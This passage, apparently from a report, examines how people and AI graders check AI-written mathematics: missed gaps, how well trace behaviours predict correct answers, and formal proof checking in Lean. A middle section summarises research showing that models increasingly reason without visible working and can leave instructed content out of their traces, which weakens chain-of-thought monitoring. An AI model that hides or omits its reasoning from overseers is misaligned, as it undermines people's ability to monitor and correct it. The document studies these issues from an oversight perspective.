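These rates come from crowdworkers and concern moral judgments, not mathematics, but they can show how much the kind of flaw might matter. If 30% of solutions were flawed, an accepted solution would have an 86% chance of being sound when every flaw was a contradiction and a 76% chance when every flaw was a missing step. In the second case, reading the solution would add only six points to the original 70%. This is discouraging for mathematics, because missing steps were by far the most common flaw on IneqMath.

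A reader has to think of something that isn't on the page to notice a gap in a solution, and people often fill the gap without realizing it. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that fluent, well-structured answers led human evaluators to supply missing links and reconcile contradictions themselves. Some AI judges also fill gaps. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes an AI grader that sometimes gave high scores to proofs that only looked complete.

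A second reader adds practically nothing if both readers miss the same flaws. Two readers with the skills in the example would raise the probability from 0.84 to 0.92 if both accepted a solution and their mistakes were independent. A second reader helps more by looking for something different. Naik and colleagues gave one model 12 prompts, each with its own way of checking a proof. The strictest prompt alone found 108 of 140 known errors, while the 12 together found nearly all of them.

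Clear instructions can also direct attention to gaps. Park and colleagues had AI models check the same altered reasoning. When asked a general question about errors, the models caught 31% of the missing steps. When the prompt described the kinds of error, they caught 79%, with no more false alarms. When asked specifically about missing steps, they caught 90% but also flagged half of the unaltered reasoning. Park and colleagues didn't test whether such instructions help people.

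Tone had a smaller effect. People reported errors in 50% of reasoning with hedged wording, such as "perhaps", and 41% of reasoning with confident wording, such as "it is evident that". These averages seem to include the unaltered reasoning, so some of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. However, Park and colleagues found that tone had its largest effect on reasoning with missing steps.

Expertise helps readers judge a solution, but experts still disagree. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level problems, several mathematicians graded AI solutions to the same 18 questions. Their grades for overall progress, on a scale from 0 to 3, matched in 56% of comparisons and were within one point in 90%. Some were grading outside their specialty, so the mathematicians who wrote the questions would probably be more reliable.

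All of this concerns fairly short or finished text. Raw traces are harder to check because the reader must work out which claims the model still relies on. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found that participants were overwhelmed by long traces and struggled to connect premises with conclusions when a trace contained branches or self-corrections.

### Signs of careful thinking

Reasoning models' traces often include questions about a step, alternative approaches and self-corrections, and a reader might take these as signs of reliable work. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, tested whether they are, using 15,282 traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They compared "thinking" models, trained to write long traces, with ordinary models mostly from the same families. GPT-4o labelled the behaviours in each trace.

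The researchers measured each behaviour's "lift", the accuracy when the behaviour is present minus the accuracy when it is absent. Because models may behave differently on hard questions, they also compared eight traces from the same small model for each of 250 MATH problems. The lift figures below are for text-only models, and the last column is for the thinking version of the small model.

| Behaviour | Frequency in thinking models | Frequency in ordinary models | Lift across all questions | Difference within the same question |
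|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing doubt | 25–85% | 4–28% | −14 points | +1 point |
| Testing hypotheses | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1 point | +5 points |
| Correcting itself | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12 points | +27 points |
| Confidence that fits the strength of the reasoning | 66% (MATH-500) | 68% (MATH-500) | +80 points | +31 points |

Thinking models express doubt much more often than ordinary ones, but a reader can infer almost nothing from it about whether the answer is right. Across all questions, responses that express doubt are less often correct. This is probably because models express doubt more often on harder questions, since the gap disappears when comparing responses to the same question. Self-correction is a better sign of a correct answer than the comparison across all questions suggests, at least for this one model.

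Justified confidence is a less useful sign of a correct answer than it looks. Of the text-only traces that GPT-4o labelled as having it, 99.6% had correct answers, but GPT-4o saw the correct answer while labelling and may have been more likely to call confidence justified when the answer was right. A reader without the answer would have to judge from the reasoning alone whether the confidence was justified, which is the original problem.

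A trace may also be tidy only because the training examples were tidy. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses synthetic grade-school problems for which a program can check every step. A model trained only on valid, concise traces still wrote invalid ones for 31.6% of its correct answers on the hardest problems. Another model, trained on traces from unrelated problems, never wrote a valid trace but still answered 82% of problems correctly when they resembled its training problems. A model can therefore learn to write coherent, brief traces from its training data without working anything out in the steps it writes.

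### How far the trace can serve as a record

One reason to believe a trace records real work is that the model couldn't have solved the problem without writing it. Causal tests supported this on hard questions, where cutting a trace short often left the model unable to answer. This reason is weakening as models learn to do more without visible steps.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reported in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people oversee these systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

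One of the tests required models to solve mathematics problems without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Models tested earlier could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. AIME contestants get three hours for 15 problems, an average of 12 minutes each. A strong model's written solution to a typical AIME problem may therefore present work the model did internally. The test shows that a model can work this way, but not how often it does so when it is free to write.

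AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over traces of tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the test didn't measure how often they leave things out in ordinary use.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without a trace if their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can make a model better at controlling what its trace contains.

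Developers can't easily avoid the first of these effects, because better text prediction is a central aim of pretraining. Changing the reward alone would therefore not keep traces informative. Wang, Low and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect proxies for how much a trace can reveal about what a model is doing, but they expect traces to reveal less as models become more capable.

### Letting a computer check the argument

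Mathematicians have never read every line of every paper they rely on. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) points out that they also judge reliability by the quality of the writing, the handling of special cases and whether the author uses familiar techniques in standard ways. These signs lose their value if one AI system writes 100 papers a day in the same competent style. The essay quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who is less motivated to read such a paper because it comes from "something who believed that what they are writing is plausible" rather than someone who believes it is true.

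OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. About 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, according to a November 2026 post by the Xena Project, which promotes proof-checking software among mathematicians. The three withdrawals don't give an error rate for the collection, since most errors in research mathematics take longer than a day to find.

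A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed logical rules, from axioms or from results it has already checked. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a small core program called the kernel does this. A reader therefore doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof, and a phrase like "careful examination" can't stand in for a missing step. Unless the kernel has a bug, it catches every invalid step, so it no longer matters what share of the model's proofs are flawed. The check also works when the answer isn't known in advance.

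The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which people still have to compare with the one they meant. The two can differ when a statement involves fractions, because Lean by default treats numbers like 13 and 39 as natural numbers and rounds division down to a whole number. Both 13/39 and 1/9 then equal 0, so Lean accepts a proof that 13/39 = 1/9, the false result of cancelling the 3s. If the statement specifies rational numbers, Lean will reject any proof of it.

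A statement can also be correct but too weak. If the problem is to find every positive integer n with n² = 2ⁿ, Lean would accept a proof that 2 and 4 are solutions, but that statement leaves out that there are no others. A theorem with contradictory assumptions is worse, because any conclusion follows from them.

Both people and AI systems make such mistakes. In *Beyond Gold Standards* (2025), an expert reviewed formal versions of mathematical statements and found errors even in the human-written reference versions. The statements were chosen because they were likely to cause trouble, so the review doesn't show how common such errors are.

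Readers also need to confirm that the code contains no unproved placeholders or extra axioms. Lean allows both, but it can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, including the one that marks a placeholder. Readers need to check the prose proof separately, because it can be flawed even when the code is valid. Reading the formal statement and its definitions is usually far less work than checking the whole proof, but the reader has to understand both the mathematics and Lean's conventions.
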